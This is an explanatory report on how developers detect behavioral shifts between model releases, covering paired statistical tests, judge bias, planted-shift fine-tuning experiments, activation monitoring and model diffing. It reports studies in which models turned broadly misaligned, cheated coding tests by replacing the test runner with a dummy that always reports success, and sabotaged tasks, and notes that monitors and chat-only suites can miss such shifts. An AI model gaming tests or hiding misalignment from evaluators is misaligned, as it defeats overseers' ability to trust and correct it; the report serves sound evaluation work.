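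*Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) has the largest set of prompts about conflicts between values. It contains more than 300,000 requests, such as whether an internet company should charge poor communities less even if this reduces its profits. A judge scores each answer from 0, strongly opposed to a value, to 6, strongly in favor. On more than 220,000 of the requests, at least two of the 12 models tested differed meaningfully. The dataset is public, and the requests that divided the models would be a good starting point for a diff suite because they clearly allow more than one answer.

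*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) instead tests consistency, using 115,000 pairs of prompts that frame opposite sides of a public debate. CFProbe, from *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), bases its dilemmas on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values and varies the context to test what changes a model's priorities.

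### How small a shift a suite can detect

Suppose a developer runs 400 unrelated prompts once on each version, and the judge marks each answer as sycophantic or not:

| | New version sycophantic | New version not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Old version sycophantic | 50 | 10 |
| Old version not sycophantic | 22 | 318 |

The sycophancy rate rose from 15% to 18%. Only the 32 prompts on which the versions disagree are evidence of a change. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test calculates how often 32 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 10. The exact result is 5.0%, right at the conventional threshold for significance. If one more prompt had drawn a sycophantic response only from the new version, the result would be 3.5%, so a single labeling error could determine whether the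 change counts as significant.

The standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance, is

SE = √[((10 + 22)/400 − (12/400)²) / 400] ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points.

The minimum detectable shift is the smallest true change that the test would detect 80% of the time. It is 2.8 standard errors, or 3.9 points here, because a result must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true shift must be another 0.84 beyond that for 80% of results to be significant. This suite would miss a true rise of 3 points more than 40% of the time.

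Without pairing, if the developer compared the two overall rates as though they came from different prompts, the minimum detectable shift would be much larger, at 7.3 points. Pairing helps because some prompts invite flattery from any version, and comparing answers to the same prompt removes that source of variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can.

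Precision grows only with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving the minimum detectable shift takes four times as many. To detect a shift of 1 point in this example, the developer would need 2.8² × 0.0791 / 0.01², or about 6,200 prompts. (The 0.0791 is the variance of the difference on a single prompt.)

Asking each prompt several times also helps, up to a point. Miller's formula for the minimum detectable shift separates the two sources of noise:

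δ = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ²_old/K + σ²_new/K) / n]

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *K* the number of answers per prompt from each version. The σ² terms measure the randomness of each version's answers, and ω² measures how much the true difference varies from prompt to prompt. A null test shows how large the randomness is. If two runs of the old version disagree on 24 of the 400 prompts (6%), and the new version is equally random, randomness accounts for 0.06 of the 0.0791 and leaves about 0.019 for ω². With five answers per prompt, the minimum detectable shift then falls from 3.9 points to 2.5. Even with unlimited answers it would not fall below 1.9, because the 400 prompts are only a sample of what users might ask.

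Paraphrases add less information than new questions because a model tends to answer them alike. Suppose the 400 prompts were 100 stems with four wordings each, and results for wordings of the same stem had a correlation of 0.5. The variance would be 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large, and the minimum detectable shift would rise from 3.9 points to 6.2. Miller found that ignoring this kind of clustering can make a standard error look a third of its true size. Kaplan avoids the mistake by repeatedly drawing whole stems at random to see how much the result varies.

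A developer who blocks a version only if it is significantly worse would release the one in the example, since its p-value of 0.0501 is just above 0.05. Under that rule, a bad version is also more likely to pass if the suite is smaller. It is safer to require evidence that any rise is below a tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points, the version in the example would fail, because its 90% interval of 0.7 to 5.3 points includes 5.

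### Testing many traits at once

A full suite might cover 40 traits. If none has changed and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the developer should expect two false alarms per release. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%, if the tests are independent. A team that gets alarms at nearly every release will soon learn to ignore them.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each trait needs a p-value of 0.125% or less. In the example, the 32 disagreements would have to split at least 26 to 6, which is a rise of 5 points, and the minimum detectable shift would increase from 3.9 points to 5.7. This helps avoid false alarms, but the developer will miss more real shifts unless they double the number of prompts.

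Another option is to test all 40 traits at the 5% level and retest the flagged ones on new prompts. The expected number of false alarms falls from 2 to 0.1. A shift that each round would catch 80% of the time has a 64% chance of being caught in both, but the second round covers few traits, so the developer can make it much larger. The prompts must be new because the old ones may have produced the alarm by chance. Kaplan took this precaution by writing new stems for the two dimensions that had stood out in a preliminary run.

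### A test that allows constant checking

A tester may want to check the results as they come in and stop once they seem clear. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra check raises the chance of a false alarm. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2024; ICLR 2025) introduces a test that avoids this problem and includes a tolerance, ε, for changes too small to matter.

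The test works like a series of bets:

1. Both versions answer a prompt, and a scorer gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, such as its toxicity.
2. A small neural network, φ, trained only on earlier prompts, tries to tell the two versions' scores apart.
3. An imaginary gambler who started with $1 bets that the network can do so. The gambler's money is multiplied by (1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε.
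4. The test raises an alarm if the gambler ever has $20.

The distance between the versions is the largest average gap, φ(old score) − φ(new score), that any network of this type could produce. If the distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the gambler can't expect to make money. A theorem by Jean Ville then limits the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 to 1 in 20. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below 5% no matter how often the tester checks.

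Richter and colleagues first set ε to zero and tested for any change in toxicity. They trained three small open models further to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for more altered ones. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. A standard test repeated after every batch gave false alarms in 2 of 24 runs (8.3%) for two of the three models. These counts are small, so the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence for the new test.

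They then added a tolerance, ε, to the test and ran it on five versions of Llama 3 8B that had extra training on tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation or writing code. With ε at 0.0038, the distance between the original model and itself under different sampling settings, the test flagged all five versions in every run of 4,000 prompts. It flagged versions less often as they raised ε toward each version's true distance from the original.

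In the translation study, the tolerance ε was about 0.0072, the change produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. Adding the examples raised Llama's average score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. Another model, Aya-23-8B, scored 0.297, and the test detected the difference in nearly all runs after 100 prompts.

The same study's results with larger models show how much the test's outcome depends on the tolerance, ε. Worked examples helped Llama 3 70B far more, so ε was 0.0604, about eight times as large. The test then found no difference between Llama without examples and Aya-23-35B in up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average score was about 55% higher. Basing the tolerance on a supposedly minor change is risky if that change is actually large. Choosing ε directly is also hard, because a distance of 0.0604 doesn't translate into a number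 of users flattered or insulted.

The method does not yet allow a separate tolerance for each behavior within one test. Richter and colleagues suggest running several tests side by side with a Bonferroni correction.

### When the judge is biased

All these methods depend on the scorer, and judge models make mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three judge models from different companies agreed only moderately on whether answers followed OpenAI's Model Spec. A judge's sycophancy ratings may also differ from people's. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticize sycophancy research for not evaluating how people perceive the answers. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) partly fills this gap with a rating scale validated on 877 people, and found that some sycophancy comes across as pleasant excitement.

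Kaplan replies that a comparison doesn't need a perfect judge. If the judge has the same biases when it scores both versions, they cancel. This is mostly right, but the shift comes out too small. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that shows why. Let q₁ be the share of sycophantic answers that the judge catches and q₀ the share of other answers that it correctly clears. Then

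judged rate = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true rate + (1 − q₀).

When the developer subtracts one version's rate from the other's, the last term disappears but the multiplier remains. For example, if a judge has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, and the true rate rises from 10% to 15%, the judged rate rises from 36% to 39%. Both judged rates are far too high, and the 5-point shift looks like 3 points. The direction is right, but detecting the shift would take almost three times as many prompts as with a perfect judge if the noise stayed the same.

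Using the same judge for both versions can still mislead if the judge scores one version more accurately than the other. Suppose the new version flatters more subtly, so the judge detects only 60% of its sycophantic answers, down from 90% for the old version, while still correctly passing 90% of non-sycophantic answers. If the true rate of sycophancy rises from 20% to 25%, the judged rate falls from 26% to 22.5%, and the developer wrongly concludes that sycophancy has decreased. This is most likely when a similar judge supplied a reward signal during training, because the training will have favored the kinds of flattery that judge misses.

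*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. On biology questions, one judge was little better than chance at marking answers from Google's Gemma 3 (q₁ + q₀ − 1 was 0.09) but noticeably better with those from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (0.38). Correcting both models' biology scores with the same error rates could give a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Two minor releases of one model are more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the judge's accuracy should differ less between them. But the shift the developer is looking for is also smaller, so a smaller difference in accuracy can hide it.

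The best safeguard is to have people label a sample of answers from each version and check that the judge is equally accurate on both. These labels can also correct the scores, but not very precisely. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it took about 200 human labels to bring the uncertainty in a single version's rate below 10 points, even if the judge could score unlimited answers. That many labels are enough to identify a bad judge, but not to confirm a shift of 1 or 2 points.

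### Traits that nobody thought to test

The main limit of a diff suite is that it detects changes only in the traits it was built to measure. A suite built after the GPT-4o rollback would probably include flattery but not goblins, which no one would have thought to add. A suite may also cover a trait only partly. *PARROT* reports that models' scores on Syco-bench's four tests are only weakly correlated, with coefficients below 0.3, so a suite that checks whether a model takes the user's side could miss that the model has become more willing to accept delusions.

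Testing more traits helps, but no developer can test them all. Zhang and colleagues drew their conflicts from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in conversation. Testing every value on that list with 400 prompts each would take 1.3 million prompts and still wouldn't reliably detect a 3-point shift in any one value. Changes that appear only in rare circumstances are even harder to detect. Richter and colleagues note that their test is not designed to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

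## Experiments that plant a known shift

When a test suite finds no difference between two real releases, either there is none or the suite is too weak to detect it. Researchers can't check the result because they don't know the true size of the shift, so they cause a shift themselves and see whether the suite detects it. They usually do this by fine-tuning a copy of a finished model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples, in this case chosen to change its behavior.

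These experiments also show how widely the effects of narrow training can spread, and therefore how many dispositions a suite for a minor release needs to cover.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary instruction-following examples, then sent each one 330 harmful requests. After one pass through the Alpaca dataset, the share of requests that received answers graded most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a test suite without those categories would have understated the change.

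Training a model on narrowly harmful data can also change its behavior on unrelated topics. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security flaws. In reply to unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers, who first reported this in February 2025, call it emergent misalignment. Copies trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did copies trained on the same flawed code when the user in the training data had asked for it, for example for teaching. The researchers therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters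 more than the code itself.

Later work has confirmed the effect but found it less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o. They also trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and found the effect in both runs for only two models, both among the largest. They criticize the original eight questions, which Betley's group had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate had been 6%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that the effect depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. Some models had seemed able to recover quickly from misalignment, but this apparent ability mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for answer length.

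A test suite written in one format can also miss a shift that appears in another. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies formatted like Python code, which resembled the training data. Some models that had seemed unaffected also gave misaligned answers in this format.

These studies trained models on example answers rather than through reinforcement learning, where a developer's reward signals shape the model. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks in the company's training environments became misaligned in other ways, including sabotage. Outsiders can't rerun that experiment because they don't have Claude's weights or the environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment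 from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but broader misalignment was inconsistent. One run gave misaligned results 65% of the time on a test about framing a colleague, but only 2.5% to 5.5% on three other tests.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less misalignment. They rewarded two large open models for passing coding tests that could be cheated, and the models found many ways to cheat. One replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about the same as before on MacDiarmid's six misalignment tests, mostly near zero. Training the same models on harmful examples did make them broadly misaligned. Yudelson and Ivanov think that reinforcement learning taught their models a set of tricks rather than a general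 disposition. They also hadn't first trained the models on documents describing the cheats, as MacDiarmid's group and the UK institute had in some of their runs.

Developers can't rely on reading the training data to predict these effects. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a model that became misaligned after training on number sequences written by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. This matters for minor releases because developers often train a new version partly on answers from an earlier one, as OpenAI did when its models' goblin habit spread.

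### A test calibrated on known doses

Most of these studies test whether a shift happens. In October 2026, Kaplan planted shifts of graded strength to measure how small a shift a test can detect. He used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. He fine-tuned copies of each on 6,000 medical questions. He trained one copy on only correct answers, and others on subtly harmful answers to some share of the questions, up to 100%. All the copies of a model had the same questions and the same amount of training, so any difference between them came from the harmful answers.

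He tested three dispositions:

- **Self-interest:** whether the model declines resources, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require. There were 30 stems with six paraphrases each, or 180 prompts.
- **Acceptance of oversight:** whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. This also had 30 stems and 180 prompts.
- **Harmful requests:** whether the model refuses 35 requests from a public benchmark, HarmBench.

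A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, labeled the answers. A shift is the difference in the share of aligned answers between a copy trained on some harmful advice and the copy trained only on correct advice.

Kaplan first ran a null test on 40 combinations of model and settings, each of which answered every prompt twice. On self-interest, the two runs were typically about 3 points apart, but the differences mostly canceled out and averaged 0.6 points. The test gave a false positive in 2 of the 40 cases for self-interest, 1 for oversight and none for harmful requests. At a 5% threshold, about 2 would be expected by chance for each measure.

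When the labeling model scored 600 answers a second time, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. Most of the noise came from randomness in the tested models' answers, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a more consistent labeling model.

The minimum detectable shift, in percentage points, varied a great deal:

| Model and setting | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
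|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11–15 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 22–23 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 20–21 |

The test is most precise for Qwen with reasoning on, whose answers vary little because it gives the aligned self-interest answer about 95% of the time. For the other two rows, Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point shift would take 50 to 140 stems. The harmful-request test is so short that it would often miss a 10-point drop in refusals in any of these settings.

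These figures assume that both versions run on the same server. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different rented servers, its self-interest score varied by up to about 3 points, as much as the smallest shift he could detect. A developer who compares a new version's score with a stored score for the old version could mistake a change of server for a change in the model.

Kaplan's preliminary run shows that an overall score can miss large shifts in individual dimensions. The overall score fell by only 2.6 points, well within the noise, while self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, although the oversight result was borderline. On the new stems, the self-interest shift was 12 points. Some shrinkage was likely because the dimension was chosen for its large effect.

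### The same weights with reasoning on and off

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the harmful training until nearly all the answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave a very different result. The table shows the change in aligned self-interest answers, in points:

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
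| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75% harmful data, a developer testing only with reasoning on would have found no shift. Kaplan's 90% interval for that comparison ran from a 2.9-point fall to a 0.9-point rise, which rules out a large shift in that setting. But with reasoning off, the same copy was 30 points less aligned. It also gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

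A little reasoning hid most of the shift. When Kaplan let the 75% copy reason for at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text) before answering, the shift fell from 21 points to 5. In a separate run, he replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots. The shift was 15 points with the dots and 23 points with no reasoning, but this difference may be due to chance.

Only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% copy combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, whereas 40% to 80% of the misaligned responses in MacDiarmid's study did.

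Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore some of the original safety training's influence. Finally, reasoning makes every copy more aligned, which leaves less room for differences near the top of the scale, although this can't account for a 30-point gap. If the first explanation is the main one, the effect should be weaker in releases whose training includes reasoning. Kaplan suggests testing this by adding reasoning to the same training examples.

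Other studies show that reasoning does not always make a model safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared four sizes of an earlier model, Qwen3, with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the smallest rise could be due to chance. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that 70% to 97% of prompts led to the same outcome, refusal or compliance, with reasoning on or off. Where outcomes changed, some models complied too readily with reasoning on, while another refused too readily.

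These two studies compare settings of a single version, while Kaplan measures how much training changed a model under each setting. Together, they give developers good reason to test every reasoning setting available to users. Changing a setting can itself be a minor release, as when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code.

Evaluators should also record how they handle replies that run out of tokens before reaching an answer. Kaplan gave Qwen up to 8,000 tokens per reply. The original model almost never ran out, but the copy trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of prompts, and the fully harmful copy on 40%. Kaplan discarded these attempts and asked again. He thinks this may have hidden part of the shift, because the longest reasoning seemed to lead to worse answers.

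### Reading a shift inside the model

A developer can also look for a shift without judging any answers. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that many traits correspond roughly to directions in these numbers. For example, moving the activations in one direction makes the model more sycophantic, and moving them the opposite way makes it less so.

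Chen and colleagues introduced a widely used version of this method, persona vectors, in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. Researchers prompt the model both to show the trait and to suppress it, average the activations in each case, and subtract one average from the other to get the trait's direction.

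Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, track seven such directions during training: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, acceptance of correction, sycophancy and confidence. Their procedure for each trait is as follows:

1. Ask the original model 30 questions under five system prompts that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite. This gives 150 sets of activations on each side.
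2. Subtract the average of the second group from the average of the first, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction **d**.
3. At regular points during training, give the model 115 neutral prompts and average its activations to get **h**.
4. Calculate the movement since the start of training, (**h**_now − **h**_start) · **d**.

Suppose there are only two activations, **d** is (0.6, 0.8), and the average moves from (1, 1) to (2, 3). The average has changed by (1, 2), so its movement along **d** is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. The real lists contain thousands of numbers.

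Nghiem and colleagues turned the seven readings into an alarm by training a statistical model to predict the rate of misaligned answers on Betley's questions. They counted a saved version as dangerous if its actual rate was above 6%. On training topics that were new to the alarm, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. An alarm based on a single "evil" persona vector missed 8 and wrongly flagged 64.

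The alarm gave little advance warning. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, it went off before the answers crossed the 6% line in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main advantage is that it saves resources, because a developer can take readings often and run the full behavioral tests only when the readings look suspicious.

Kaplan ran the same group's code on his own copies. With 75% harmful data, Qwen's power-seeking reading moved 71% as far as it did with 100%, and its self-interest shift with reasoning off was also 71% of its full size. The internal readings and the behavior moved together in Llama too. They diverged only in Qwen with reasoning on, where the answers barely changed. The readings come from the prompt, before reasoning begins, so they can show what the model has learned without predicting what it will say after reasoning.

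A reading can also move for harmless reasons. Training Qwen on correct medical advice moved its power-seeking reading about twice as far as the further shift that harmful answers added, yet the copy trained on correct advice did not become more self-interested. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) also suggests that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal behavior. Almost every minor release that changes the weights would therefore move some readings. Nghiem and colleagues' combined alarm was less prone to this problem. When they trained models on harmless advice about extreme sports, the readings moved up to 72% as far as they did with dangerous advice, but the alarm rarely went off because the pattern across the seven traits was different.

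However, the alarm needs recalibrating when the training changes. Nghiem and colleagues built it using a light form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights. When they trained all the weights instead, it missed about a fifth of dangerous versions. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model not used in the calibration, it missed all of them, and still missed 16% after recalibration. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. A developer could face this problem if the previous release had already shifted, as GPT-4o's had by April 2025.

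Steering experiments provide better evidence that some internal features help cause misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially activating it steered the original model toward misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open models. Changing a single feature could make an aligned model misaligned in up to 62% of answers, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. But Rao and colleagues found that another internal sign of misalignment, a sudden change in the small set of weights added by fine-tuning, did not consistently match behavior.

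*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another interpretation, which Kaplan adopts, that narrow training wears away the alignment a model already has. If so, a developer might expect refusals to weaken too. Betley's insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, which fits better with a change of persona. But Kaplan's harmful copies refused less often, so testing refusals may reveal some shifts of this kind and miss others.

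Internal readings require access to the model's activations. Developers have this access for their own models, and anyone can get it for a model with downloadable weights. Customers and outside auditors who can use a closed model only through an API usually can't get it. Kaplan's results suggest that they could recover much of the same information by testing with reasoning off, if the provider allows that.

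### From planted shifts to real releases

Kaplan's models have 8 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models, so his detection limits and doses may not apply to commercial systems. Larger models may also shift more easily. Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. In Betley's experiments, the rate of misaligned answers was about 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1.

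The planted harm was also much cruder than anything a developer would knowingly put into an update. Even with reasoning off, Kaplan could not clearly distinguish the copy trained on 25% harmful answers from the one trained on correct advice. An ordinary update might produce a smaller shift, which would take a larger suite to detect. But training on correct advice also appeared to weaken refusals. With reasoning off, that copy of Qwen refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the original. Kaplan had not planned this comparison, but the result agrees with what Qi and colleagues found in 2023. A developer should run the refusal tests even when an update contains only good data.

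Kaplan's main tests were all chat questions, but many people now use models as agents that carry out tasks. When MacDiarmid's group gave their misaligned model further safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat tests but remained misaligned in agent tasks. A model could therefore pass a chat suite and still be misaligned in agent tasks, especially if the suite's questions resemble the safety training.

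A change of tone is the planted shift most like a real minor release. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 1,617 real conversations and had the assistant's replies rewritten to be warmer, with the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the new replies. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and about 12 when the user also expressed emotion.

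Standard tests missed most of this. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on a cold version of the same replies. Their accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the errors. Asking for warmth in the system prompt also raised error rates, though less consistently. A developer planning a friendlier update therefore has good reason to test whether the model still corrects users who are sad and mistaken.

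Kaplan recommends a similar control to organizations that fine-tune a model on their own data. They would train a second copy with the same settings and the same amount of data, but without the questionable part of the data. This requires another training run.

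## Finding differences that no test was written for

Researchers who plant a shift in a model know what to test for, but a developer preparing a minor release usually doesn't. Model diffing means looking for systematic differences between two models without deciding beforehand what those differences might be. It produces a list of candidate differences, such as "the new version gives shorter answers", which the developer then has to check.

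Some diffing methods need only the two versions' answers, so outsiders can use them on closed models. Others need each version's next-word probabilities or internal activations.

### Asking a language model what changed

The most direct method is to have a language model read pairs of answers and describe how they differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, do this in five steps:

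1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences it finds, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
3. Software replaces the models' names with a placeholder and groups differences that have similar meanings. The placeholder puts "Model A is wordier" and "Model B is wordier" in the same group.
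4. Gemini summarizes each group as one testable hypothesis, which names the model that most of the group's differences pointed to. The researchers drop a group if that majority is below 65%.
5. A judge model checks each hypothesis on the original answers and then on 500 new prompts. It sees both answers in random order and picks the one that shows the behavior more, or neither. It isn't told which model the hypothesis names.

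The new prompts weed out chance patterns, as they do when a developer retests a flagged trait.

Kempf and colleagues report two results for each hypothesis. Frequency is the share of new prompts on which the judge picks one of the two answers, and accuracy is how often it then picks the model that the hypothesis names. An accuracy of 50% is chance. Earlier work used a single score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which can hide whether a difference is rare but consistent or common but slight. For example, a behavior that appears on 10% of prompts and always in the same model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time.

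### Counting concepts with a sparse autoencoder

The other main method uses counts instead of the language model's impressions. A model's activations mix many concepts together in one list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to convert this list into a much longer one, almost all zeros, and to reconstruct the original from it. Because so few entries are active (nonzero) at once, each tends to represent one recognizable concept, called a feature. For example, one feature might be active only on text about dogs. A language model labels each feature by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that don't.

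Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) use these features to compare texts in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They run both models' answers through a third model, the "reader", for which they have about 61,500 labeled features. They then count how many answers from each model activate each feature, and rank the features by the difference. If a feature for clarifying questions is active in 300 of 1,000 old answers and 500 of 1,000 new ones, the difference is 20 percentage points, which puts the feature near the top of the list. A language model then summarizes the top features as hypotheses about how the two models differ. The method also works on closed models, because all the activations come from the reader.

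Jiang and colleagues found that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions about 20 points more often than other leading models. In their tests, methods that used only language models cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences.

Kempf and colleagues made one important change to this method by giving the reader the prompts as well as the answers. Jiang's group had given only the answers, but "Yes, you should do it" means something very different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?"

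### Three tests of the two methods

Kempf and colleagues compared the methods on three qualities. Generalization is how well a hypothesis holds on new prompts, measured by frequency and accuracy. Interestingness is how much a practitioner would care about the difference if it were real. Abstraction ranges from single words and punctuation to a model's whole way of reasoning. Three language models scored interestingness and abstraction from 1 to 5.

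The first pair of models was Qwen 2.5 7B and a copy trained on risky financial advice, which makes a model broadly misaligned. The second was Gemma 2 9B and a copy trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The third was a real minor release, the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview from September 2025. The table shows some of the hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest |
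|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 |
| Trained Qwen gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 |
| Trained Qwen gives potentially harmful advice as an overconfident, simple solution | Autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 |
| Gemini preview organizes information in tables | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 |
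| Gemini preview uses more of the symbols that make up tables | Autoencoder | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.0 |
| Stable Gemini prefers continuous narrative | Language model | 84.6% | 15.6% | 1.33 |

Both methods found the harmful advice in Qwen. The language-model method also found that the trained copy's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Surprisingly, the autoencoder method missed this change. One likely reason is that it records whether a concept appears in an answer, not how long the answer is.

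Neither method found Gemma's assumption about gender. Both instead found side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. The assumption does show up when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were well suited to revealing it. Kempf and colleagues sampled 200 more answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of each model's answers assumed a female user, and the difference between the models wasn't significant. The judge was also inconsistent. It labeled one travel guide advising modest dress "especially for women" as assuming a female reader, but not another with almost the same wording.

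The Gemini result is the most relevant to minor releases, because nobody had planted or documented the differences. Both methods found that the preview used more structured formatting. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by counting the share of answers with tables, which had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations, which had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. But the average accuracy of the hypotheses was only 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the autoencoder, compared with over 87% for the planted changes. Real revisions seem harder to describe reliably than planted ones, and the differences found here concerned format and style rather than values.

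Overall, the methods were about equally accurate and interesting. The language-model method gave more abstract descriptions, averaging 3.8 to 4.3 on the five-point scale, compared with 2.4 to 3.5 for the autoencoder. That is an advantage when describing a change in disposition, because a developer learns more from "gives harmful advice" than from one of the autoencoder's other hypotheses about Qwen, that the trained copy used more connecting words in sentences that encouraged harmful actions.

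### Controlling false leads

A comparison that tests dozens of hypotheses will find some differences by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a stricter statistical check. The researchers group prompts by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes one hypothesis about how the two models differ. Another model then scores new answers by how well they fit the hypothesis, without being told which model wrote them. The researchers keep a hypothesis only if the scores clearly separate the two models.

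They set the threshold with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, so that at most 5% of the reported findings are expected to be false. The procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, so it suits a search whose results people will check anyway.
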